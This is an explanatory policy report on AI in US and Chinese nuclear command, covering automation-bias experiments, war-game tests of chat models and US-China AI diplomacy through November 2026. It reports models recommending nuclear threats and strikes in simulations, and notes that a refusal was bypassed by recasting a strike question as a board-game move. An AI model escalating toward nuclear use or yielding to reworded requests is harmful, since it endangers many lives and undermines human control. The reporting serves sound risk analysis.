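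People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. A minister or general who uses a chatbot now and then could well be in the group most prone to over-reliance.

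Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove that.

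The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds in which the AI contradicted their first answer. Some may have been confident in their own judgement. Even so, the result doesn't fit the common picture of an officer who follows every AI recommendation.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a nuclear crisis. The cadets were students in their early twenties looking at pictures of aircraft, which they could check against a guide, whereas a president has no such reference for checking a forecast of what Beijing will do next. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

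People may trust a reliable system too much. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Nuclear warning software might work well for years before it fails, and by then its users may have stopped checking it.

### From a game to a command centre

Most of these experiments used general chat models with no access to military data. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say any such system needs separate testing because it may behave differently. It could be better or worse. Much of the software in nuclear command also does a different kind of work. For example, a program that sorts infrared signals doesn't choose between a threat and a strike, so the experiments didn't test how well it works.

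The common objection that games can't reproduce real stakes is serious for games with human players, but it has less force against tests of models. Human players know that nobody will die, and they tend to act more readily than they would in reality. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. There's no reason to think that a model would acquire this fear in a real command centre, because a real crisis would reach it as another set of inputs.

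However, the description of the task does affect how models respond. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates may therefore be higher than they would be if someone asked the same models plainly. His results also suggest that an officer could get around a refusal by rewording the request.

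A real recommendation would also have to pass through an organisation, and any commander on the president's conference call could object to it. But an organisation can also add errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff with no personal bias could still make serious mistakes if standard procedures required them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified.

No one has yet put a model's advice in front of experienced officers during a simulated nuclear crisis and compared their decisions with those of officers who had no such advice. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of work among the next steps. Until someone does it, multiplying the rate at which models recommend nuclear threats by the rate at which cadets accept wrong advice would give a meaningless number. The evidence is good enough to say that a general chat model shouldn't recommend nuclear options to a president,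 but not that AI support as a whole makes nuclear war more likely.

Payne accepts part of this. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve.

### How AI could improve a decision

People under stress sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Excluding software from the decision would not have prevented the attack.

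The most promising use of AI in nuclear command is finding errors. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD added programs that compared outgoing warnings with the underlying data. An AI system could do this more broadly, for instance by detecting that the number of reported missiles is changing in a way it would not in a real attack, or that two command centres are receiving different figures. Its mistakes would be less dangerous if it could only request another check and never confirm an attack by itself. It would also need data from outside the faulty equipment, as the officers did in 1980.

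AI might also give leaders more time. If staff needed five minutes to combine the sensor reports and software needed two, the president would gain three minutes for a decision that may have to be made in less than ten. But checking the software's output would also take time, and if it took three minutes, there would be no gain. Commanders could also use the extra minutes to prepare a faster launch instead of waiting for better evidence. Whether faster software makes a crisis safer therefore depends on how procedures require people to use the time it saves.

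An AI system that read the other side accurately might also prevent a panicked response. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on research suggesting that restraint gets harder when rivals know less about each other's strength and resolve. Payne's games give some reason for caution, because his models predicted their opponents fairly well only until a deadline approached and the opponents changed their behaviour. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but Gemini still predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn.

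Models could also suggest courses of action that a prepared list leaves out. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The arms control questions had originally asked only whether to cooperate. With the extra option, 14 of 24 answers rejected both original choices and proposed cooperating on conditions. Panda and Reddie would use models in exercises to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. That seems a sensible place to start, because players have time to question the output and errors have no irreversible consequences.

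None of this is evidence that AI has improved a nuclear decision, or would. But the West Point results do suggest that people can learn to use such advice more carefully. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they said it was still in testing. This is sensible if the description is true. It would be hard to establish that a program for recommending a response to a nuclear attack had been thoroughly tested, since there are no past nuclear wars to test it on.

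## How do the United States and China use AI in their nuclear forces, and what limits do they declare?

Neither the United States nor China has published a full account of the software in its nuclear forces, and the experiments with chat models can't show what that software is. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pieced together what is known from official documents, technical journals, and media and industry reports. She found that the two governments agree in their statements on human control of nuclear decisions. She also found signs that both are putting more AI into nuclear weapons and the systems around them.

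The evidence is uneven. An official statement puts a government on record, but it may be vague. A contract shows that a military unit ordered a product, but not that the product works or that nuclear forces use it. A journal article may show only what its author thinks is possible.

### American forces and the AI in them

The United States has fewer than 800 launchers for strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. American policy allows the president to launch on warning and to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include a major non-nuclear attack.

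In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that this policy was "very good" and that he did not expect to conduct another formal review, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports. Two days later he told a House committee that his team was thinking about a "nuclear strategy", which he could not describe in public.

The best-documented American uses of AI are in building and maintaining nuclear weapons. In March 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, released an AI strategy. It plans to use AI to speed up design and simulation, compare inspection data with computer models, and monitor the condition of stored weapons. The national laboratories also use OpenAI models, according to Saalman. These uses are official, and people generally have time to check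 for errors.

There is less evidence about the use of AI in operations. Saalman lists diagnostics for bomber crews' communication terminals and for the US Air Force's nuclear command, control and communications equipment, as well as maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber. But she describes these as areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated", so it is unclear how much of it is in service.

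General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said the command needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems architecture. His remarks suggest that most of the AI he had in mind for nuclear decisions had not yet been adopted.

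The wider American military has since moved quickly to adopt AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects to speed up the use of generative AI. The 15 planned uses included command and control and decision support. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Neither announcement proves that AI now advises anyone on nuclear use. But a nuclear planner with a chatbot on a classified computer could use it to draft an assessment even if no one had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

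### What Washington has promised

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and stop using nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes this as the first official policy of its kind among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises.

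In June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used. Two months later, the United States, Britain and France made a joint promise very similar to the American one, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Congress adopted a weaker version. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, first gave the opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help model how weapons work. It then declared as national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three ways in which this could happen:

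- through "the functionality of weapons systems"
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- through a breach of "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

The last item covers carrying out a decision but not the information the president bases it on. Using software alone to prepare the warning and the recommendation could therefore violate the 2022 promise without violating this part of the act. The section also contains no penalty and no ban on spending. A stricter bill, which members of both chambers introduced in 2023, would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control".

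Later legislation has not closed the gap. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* allows the NNSA to support national-security AI research outside the Department of Energy, as long as it recovers the full cost and its nuclear mission does not suffer. The fiscal 2027 provisions described in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) would require reports and briefings on arms control and reducing nuclear risks, but would not limit AI.

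Strategic Command has echoed the 2022 promise. Cotton said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In his March 2025 testimony, two months after Trump returned to office, he repeated the sentence from the 2022 review.

The Pentagon applies a different standard to conventional weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive, argues that the word falsely implies that someone supervises a weapon continuously until it hits. The two standards are harder to keep separate for aircraft that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. The same targeting software on a B-52 might need to meet one standard on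 a conventional mission and another on a nuclear one.

### Whether the American promise still stands

In February 2026 Saalman wrote that it was unclear whether the 2022 promise still applied, though nobody had explicitly overturned it. Colby's testimony a month later added to the doubt because he praised the 2018 policy, which predates the promise. At the NPT review conference that spring, the United States named its National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy, not a posture review, as its latest publications on nuclear policy.

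The administration answered the question in May 2026, in its national report to the same conference. It promised that a person would stay in the loop "in all cases", both in preparing the information behind a president's decision to start or end nuclear use and in carrying that decision out. The new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to" but does not clearly narrow the earlier promise.

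A month later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It does not contain the word "nuclear". It rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSM-25, "and associated guidance", so any nuclear restriction that existed only in that guidance lapsed. But the promise itself rests on the 2022 review and the May 2026 report, and the memorandum withdraws neither.

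On the public record, the United States has kept the promise. Its classified position is unknown, because Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days that could repeat the promise, qualify it or leave it out. The promise is a policy statement rather than a law, so a president could change it without Congress.

The memorandum's general standard for AI is less strict than the nuclear promise. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A human on the loop would meet that definition. If officials treated warning or advisory software as ordinary national-security AI, they could comply with the memorandum while breaking the promise of May 2026.

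The memorandum also makes it harder for a company to enforce its own limits. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A developer that opposed nuclear uses could still refuse to sell its model, but could not count on being able to disable it later.

Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September 2026. Even a strict new version might not apply to software that advises a president. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the existing directive governs autonomous weapons and does not cover AI use more generally or specific ways of testing it.

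### China's forces and launch on warning

SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, 2026). SIPRI says China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields by January 2026. Liang (2026) reports in Arms Control Today a US intelligence assessment that about a third of the silos at the new bases held intercontinental missiles. The Arms Control Association puts China's strategic launchers at about 550.

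Less is known about how China would order a launch. A 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, concluded that orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. The Chinese government has not confirmed this. Such a route would make a launch quicker, but fewer people could question the order.

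China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, a policy known as no first use. It restated this policy in two white papers in 2025 and said that it keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security". A country that waits until it has been hit has less need for fast decisions. If its leaders received a false alarm, they would still expect to see explosions before retaliating, much as Soviet leaders did in Podvig's account.

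Launch on warning would remove that protection. The closest thing to official evidence of such a move is the November 2025 white paper, in which the government described building "capabilities in strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". A launch-on-warning force would need all of these except perhaps missile penetration. The new silos also give the government a motive to adopt launch on warning, because an enemy can target fixed silos in advance.

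But early warning is also useful to a country that intends to wait until missiles land before firing back, because it gives commanders time to disperse mobile missiles, move leaders to safety and protect communications. The passage doesn't say that China would fire before incoming missiles landed. The claim that China is shifting to launch on warning is therefore an inference from what it is building, and its launch procedures are unknown.

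Beijing could argue that launch on warning is compatible with no first use because the enemy would already have fired, but that argument holds only if the warning is correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could cause instability by weakening confidence in a country's ability to retaliate, even without destroying that ability. It could do this, for instance, by helping the United States find and track mobile missile launchers. Leaders would then face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war.

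Chen and Zhu didn't think this was inevitable. A country could strengthen its silos so that enough missiles survived a first strike, which would let its leaders wait. It could also deceive or attack the enemy's sensors. They acknowledged that such competition could lead to miscalculation and accidental escalation.

American analysts have a similar fear about submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors could make American missile submarines easier to find, and suggested considering land-based missiles that move by road. If either country responded by preparing to launch sooner, AI would have shortened the time for a nuclear decision even if no nuclear command system used it.

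### What is known about Chinese AI

China is thought to be building early-warning satellites and new radars, including some that can detect objects beyond the horizon. Saalman expects AI to help sort their data. Public evidence about particular systems is mostly indirect.

| System or task | Evidence in Saalman's survey | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data from several radars | A state missile manufacturer began work on AI for this in 2015 | Whether missile-warning radars use it |
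| Predicting the path of hypersonic missiles | A 2022 press report on work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy | Whether it has gone beyond research |
| Recognising objects in satellite images | A reported 95% precision rate for small objects on the Jilin-1 commercial satellite | Whether nuclear forces rely on these images |
| Decision-making software | An army contract with the company 4Paradigm | Whether anyone uses it for nuclear decisions |
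| H-6N bomber | Inference from the sort of tasks AI could perform on such an aircraft | Whether the bomber has any AI on board |

The evidence from Chinese contracts also has limits. Much of it comes from purchases made in 2020, so it reveals little about what the armed forces bought after large language models became widely available. Public contracts are likely to omit the most secret nuclear work. They can show that the military wants AI for surveillance and decision-making, but not how large a role it has given AI in nuclear command.

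Saalman's summary sometimes makes firmer claims than her detailed evidence supports. In the summary, she lists precision guidance in the DF-26 missile and decision-making functions in the H-6N bomber among the AI-related advances that China has integrated. In the body, she says only that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26's accuracy and that the H-6N "may" contain some AI. She also notes that China's submarine-launched missiles don't feature in its discussions of AI.

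The evidence of Chinese military interest in language models is more direct. Military researchers have connected an experimental system to Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, two commercial chatbots, to teach the system about unpredictable human opponents. The military has also used the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. These reports are a reason to test Chinese models for the escalation researchers have found in war games, but they don't show that China uses a chatbot in its nuclear command.

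Chinese writers disagree about AI in early warning. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, argued that AI could make nuclear warning more reliable and reduce the danger of misjudgement. Chen and Zhu likewise thought that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they distrusted each other. But Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyber governance, warned in 2025 that leaders might not understand an opaque system well enough to trust its decisions in an emergency. Podvig raised a similar concern about the false alarms of 1980.

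These writings are weak evidence of official plans. Most of the authors Saalman discusses in detail are academics, and she notes that their work draws heavily on Western writing and American programmes. The military articles that Yuan (2026) cites cover broader subjects, such as how AI changes the balance between attack and defence and how generative AI might be used in future wars. An article about AI in early warning may therefore reflect its author's reading about the American military as much as it reflects the Chinese military.

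### What Beijing has promised

China made its first major statement on military AI in a position paper for a United Nations conference in December 2021. The paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the strategic balance, as Lonergan notes. It said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not identify those systems. Being able to suspend a system is also closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, because the system could act before anyone approved.

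China first tied its position explicitly to nuclear weapons in the November 2024 statement with Biden. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it returned to more general language, saying that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

Saalman sees the return to general wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. That is possible, but the white paper doesn't withdraw the 2024 statement, and it would be odd to argue that nuclear weapons are not relevant weapons systems. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times. His reported remarks were similarly broad and didn't settle which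 weapons the wording covers.

The greater weakness is that neither China's own texts nor the Biden-Xi statement clearly covers early-warning radars or software that advises the Central Military Commission. The American promise does cover such systems, but Washington hasn't published enough about them for outsiders to see how it applies the promise.

In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was unclear whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement. Either country may have done so without announcing it, since changes to nuclear command would probably be secret.

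Saalman suggests that talks could start with particular functions of AI, because technical and industry reports allow a more even comparison than official doctrine does. This would be easiest for satellites, drones and missile guidance, where public information is available on both countries' work. It would be much harder for early warning and advice to leaders, where a hidden error could matter most and neither government wants to explain its system to the other.

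## What have the United States and China agreed since 2023?

The two governments have put very little about AI in writing together. Some of what newspapers report as agreements appears in texts that both sides published. The rest comes from a readout, which is one government's account of a meeting, or from an official's remark to journalists. The difference matters because a government can easily disown words that only the other side has reported.

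### From California to Lima

Biden and Xi met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Both governments said afterwards that their officials would hold talks on AI, which the White House said were meant to address the risks of advanced systems and make them safer. The presidents also restored contacts between their armed forces. China had cut several of these in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

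US and Chinese officials held the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate readouts rather than a joint statement. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

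American and Chinese officials held separate talks on nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, the first in almost five years. In July 2024 China suspended the talks because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. The arms sales were unrelated to nuclear arms control, and Beijing could end the talks without losing much.

Four months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither side signed anything, but both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their accounts of the meeting.

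Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, has given two reasons why such a seemingly obvious sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing nuclear risks. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China would be openly departing from Moscow's position by accepting it from Washington.

The distrust has some basis. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions leads to questions about the decision process, and the answers could help an enemy plan an attack on the command system. Chinese officials may have worried that making this promise, though harmless in itself, would lead to a series of American requests for details.

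None of these is an objection to human control itself, and there is no sign that Beijing wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. The sentence that both sides finally accepted did not require either country to disclose anything, allow inspections or change its forces, which probably made it easier for China to agree.

### From nuclear decisions to non-state groups

In May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful AI models. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed officials and prompted the announcement.

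This was one official's description of a plan. "Protocol" could mean shared rules on who may use a model, a procedure for warning each other, or just an agreed way of holding talks. At the May summit, the two governments set up formal bodies for trade and for investment, but they did not announce a dialogue on AI until September.

The next talks took place in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes them as candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges held as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. Bessent discussed such an emergency mechanism with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI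 supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Bessent also named subjects for later talks, including protocols for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control and the possible spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He said the two sides could discuss these subjects, but did not say that China had agreed to act on them.

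The change of negotiators may matter as much as the change of subject. Sullivan's team at the White House negotiated the sentence on nuclear decisions. In 2026 the main contacts on AI were the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier, who were also negotiating over tariffs, coal and soybeans. They met often and had their leaders' attention, so AI could get onto the agenda quickly. But neither runs nuclear forces, and an agreement to change how early-warning software works would need the involvement of both militaries.

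### The September summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published a list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), much of which also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

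The two lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. These are the firmest AI commitments of 2026, because each government has published them in its own name.

They also lack detail. Neither list defines an incident, says which office would receive an alert, or sets a date by which the channel must work. The passages on AI don't mention nuclear weapons, non-state groups or cyberattacks. "Risks" is broad enough to include all of these, but China could attend every session of the dialogue and decline to discuss any of them without breaking a commitment.

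The lists differ on the date of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026". Both wrote "next" rather than "first", which suggests they counted the New York talks as the opening exchange, although Yeni Şafak described the November session as the inaugural one. Beijing may date the dialogue back to the earlier Geneva talks. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", nearly the same name Chinese officials had used for the Geneva talks.

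The two countries also differ over what to call the technology. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's list uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", which doesn't commit China to using the term. Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

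The name is a trivial matter, but it shows how much the two governments' accounts of one conversation can differ. Even in a written list of results, the White House reported that Xi had agreed to something his own government would not confirm. That is a reason for caution when an American official reports a more important concession by Xi and there is no Chinese text to check it against.

Each list also contains a security item that the other lacks. According to the American list, Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with China and Russia, but the list does not include China's answer. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum would be useful in a crisis whether or not AI had caused it, but the militaries have not yet concluded it.

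Neither list repeats the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, though neither government withdrew it. The Trump administration had promised in May to keep a human in the loop in US forces. But a promise each country makes separately is less reassuring than one the leaders make to each other, and the September visit was an obvious chance for Trump to renew what Biden had agreed.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He also said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

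Trump wanted much less. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought China wanted to stop American progress, and he said "I'm not looking to open it up" about sharing AI with China.

A dialogue and an alert line were compatible with both leaders' positions. They did not require Trump to give up anything he wanted to keep, and Xi could present them as a step towards the cooperation he had asked for. Anything more ambitious, such as joint testing of models, would have conflicted with Trump's refusal to share and perhaps with Chinese secrecy.

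### Expectations before Shenzhen

In his speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue in more detail than either list had. He said the two countries had launched it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

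These were only American expectations, and they were hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks in September. A method for testing whether a model can break into a power grid is sensitive because it shows what the testers think such an attack requires. The two governments could still compare general procedures, such as how long to test a model and who should do it, without sharing the tests.

Relations were getting worse in other ways. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. When asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The next day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies use by renting computing power in overseas data centres.

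In 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it did not call off the summit, where Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. This suggests that the AI talks can survive at least some friction. But the talks had not yet required China to do anything difficult, and arms sales to Taiwan would be a harder test than chip restrictions.

### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

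Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called very important. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* lists it among the achievements he claimed for the trip.

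Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ slightly in meaning. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first description, taken literally, covers every military decision, down to a ship's defensive gun firing at an incoming missile. The other two cover only major operations. Trump probably didn't accept the broad version, because American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each shot. His administration was also expanding its use of such weapons. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be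 Autonomous’*).

The narrower version would still cover more than the Lima sentence, because major military actions include not only nuclear strikes but also large missile attacks with conventional warheads, which Biden and Xi had left out. But it is also weaker, because they had promised human "control" over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of a human being "involved". That word could describe a human on the loop, or an officer whose approval is only a formality.

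Xinhua gave a different account of the meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

Xinhua also presented this as Xi's opinion. Elsewhere in the same account it reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it did distinguish between what Xi proposed and what both leaders accepted. It put human control of AI among the things Xi had proposed. (The plan is for what both governments call a relationship of "strategic stability". Among nuclear specialists that phrase usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi used it much more broadly, for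 a relationship in which cooperation comes first and competition stays within limits.)

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information but got no reply before publication, Frudd reports. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

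Trump's remarks give Bessent some support. At a press conference on 20 November he said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". After the summit he also told a Fox News correspondent that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. But the reports do not quote him mentioning military decisions. In his speech at APEC he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though a promise between two governments about their own armed forces is not necessarily globalist regulation.

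Bessent may well have described the conversation fairly. China has said since 2021 that relevant weapon systems must be under human control, so Xi could have agreed with Trump without changing his position. The two leaders may have agreed in general terms, and Bessent may have added "major military actions" in his summary. Or Xi may have accepted those words but not wanted them in a Chinese text before his military had studied them.

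Either way, the result is weaker than what Biden and Xi produced in Lima. Washington cannot cite a Chinese statement that forbids putting an AI system in charge of a missile brigade, except where the decision is about nuclear weapons. Beijing has the same problem with the United States, although it can at least quote the treasury secretary.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the idea behind the agreement. He argued that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. Bessent's words don't set those limits, because nobody has said which actions are "major". Trump and Xi may be able to settle this in December, when both are expected at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

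According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent reported a "very robust discussion" in Shenzhen about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used together in 1985, does not specify who or what may decide to start such a war.

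Bessent's CNBC interview is also relevant to the other half of the agenda, attacks by non-state groups. He said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In May he had described powerful models in the wrong hands as a danger to both countries, but he now described Chinese models as the source of the danger. This doesn't rule out cooperation against criminals, but it gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the talks are aimed at Chinese companies.

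### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the dialogue, and neither does the Reuters report on Bessent's interview the next day. Bessent had said that the two sides would use the APEC talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would deal with misuse of AI.

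The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested in September that the promised session was probably the leaders' own summit in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise, because Xi raised AI safety there and Bessent reported an agreement on military use. But the leaders met for only an hour and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. They can't have got far into how to test a model or trace an attack, and a few minutes of talk between two presidents differs from regular work by specialists.

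Neither September list names anyone to lead the dialogue. In the United States, Bessent has announced the dialogue's plans and results, and he discussed the incident mechanism with He Lifeng, so the economic teams may be running it. In China, however, the foreign ministry published the agreement and has answered questions about it. The two governments may not have decided who is in charge, or they may have decided but not announced it.

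On 16 November, shortly before the summit, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the two governments had been relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian news report, said that the details were still expected in the coming days.

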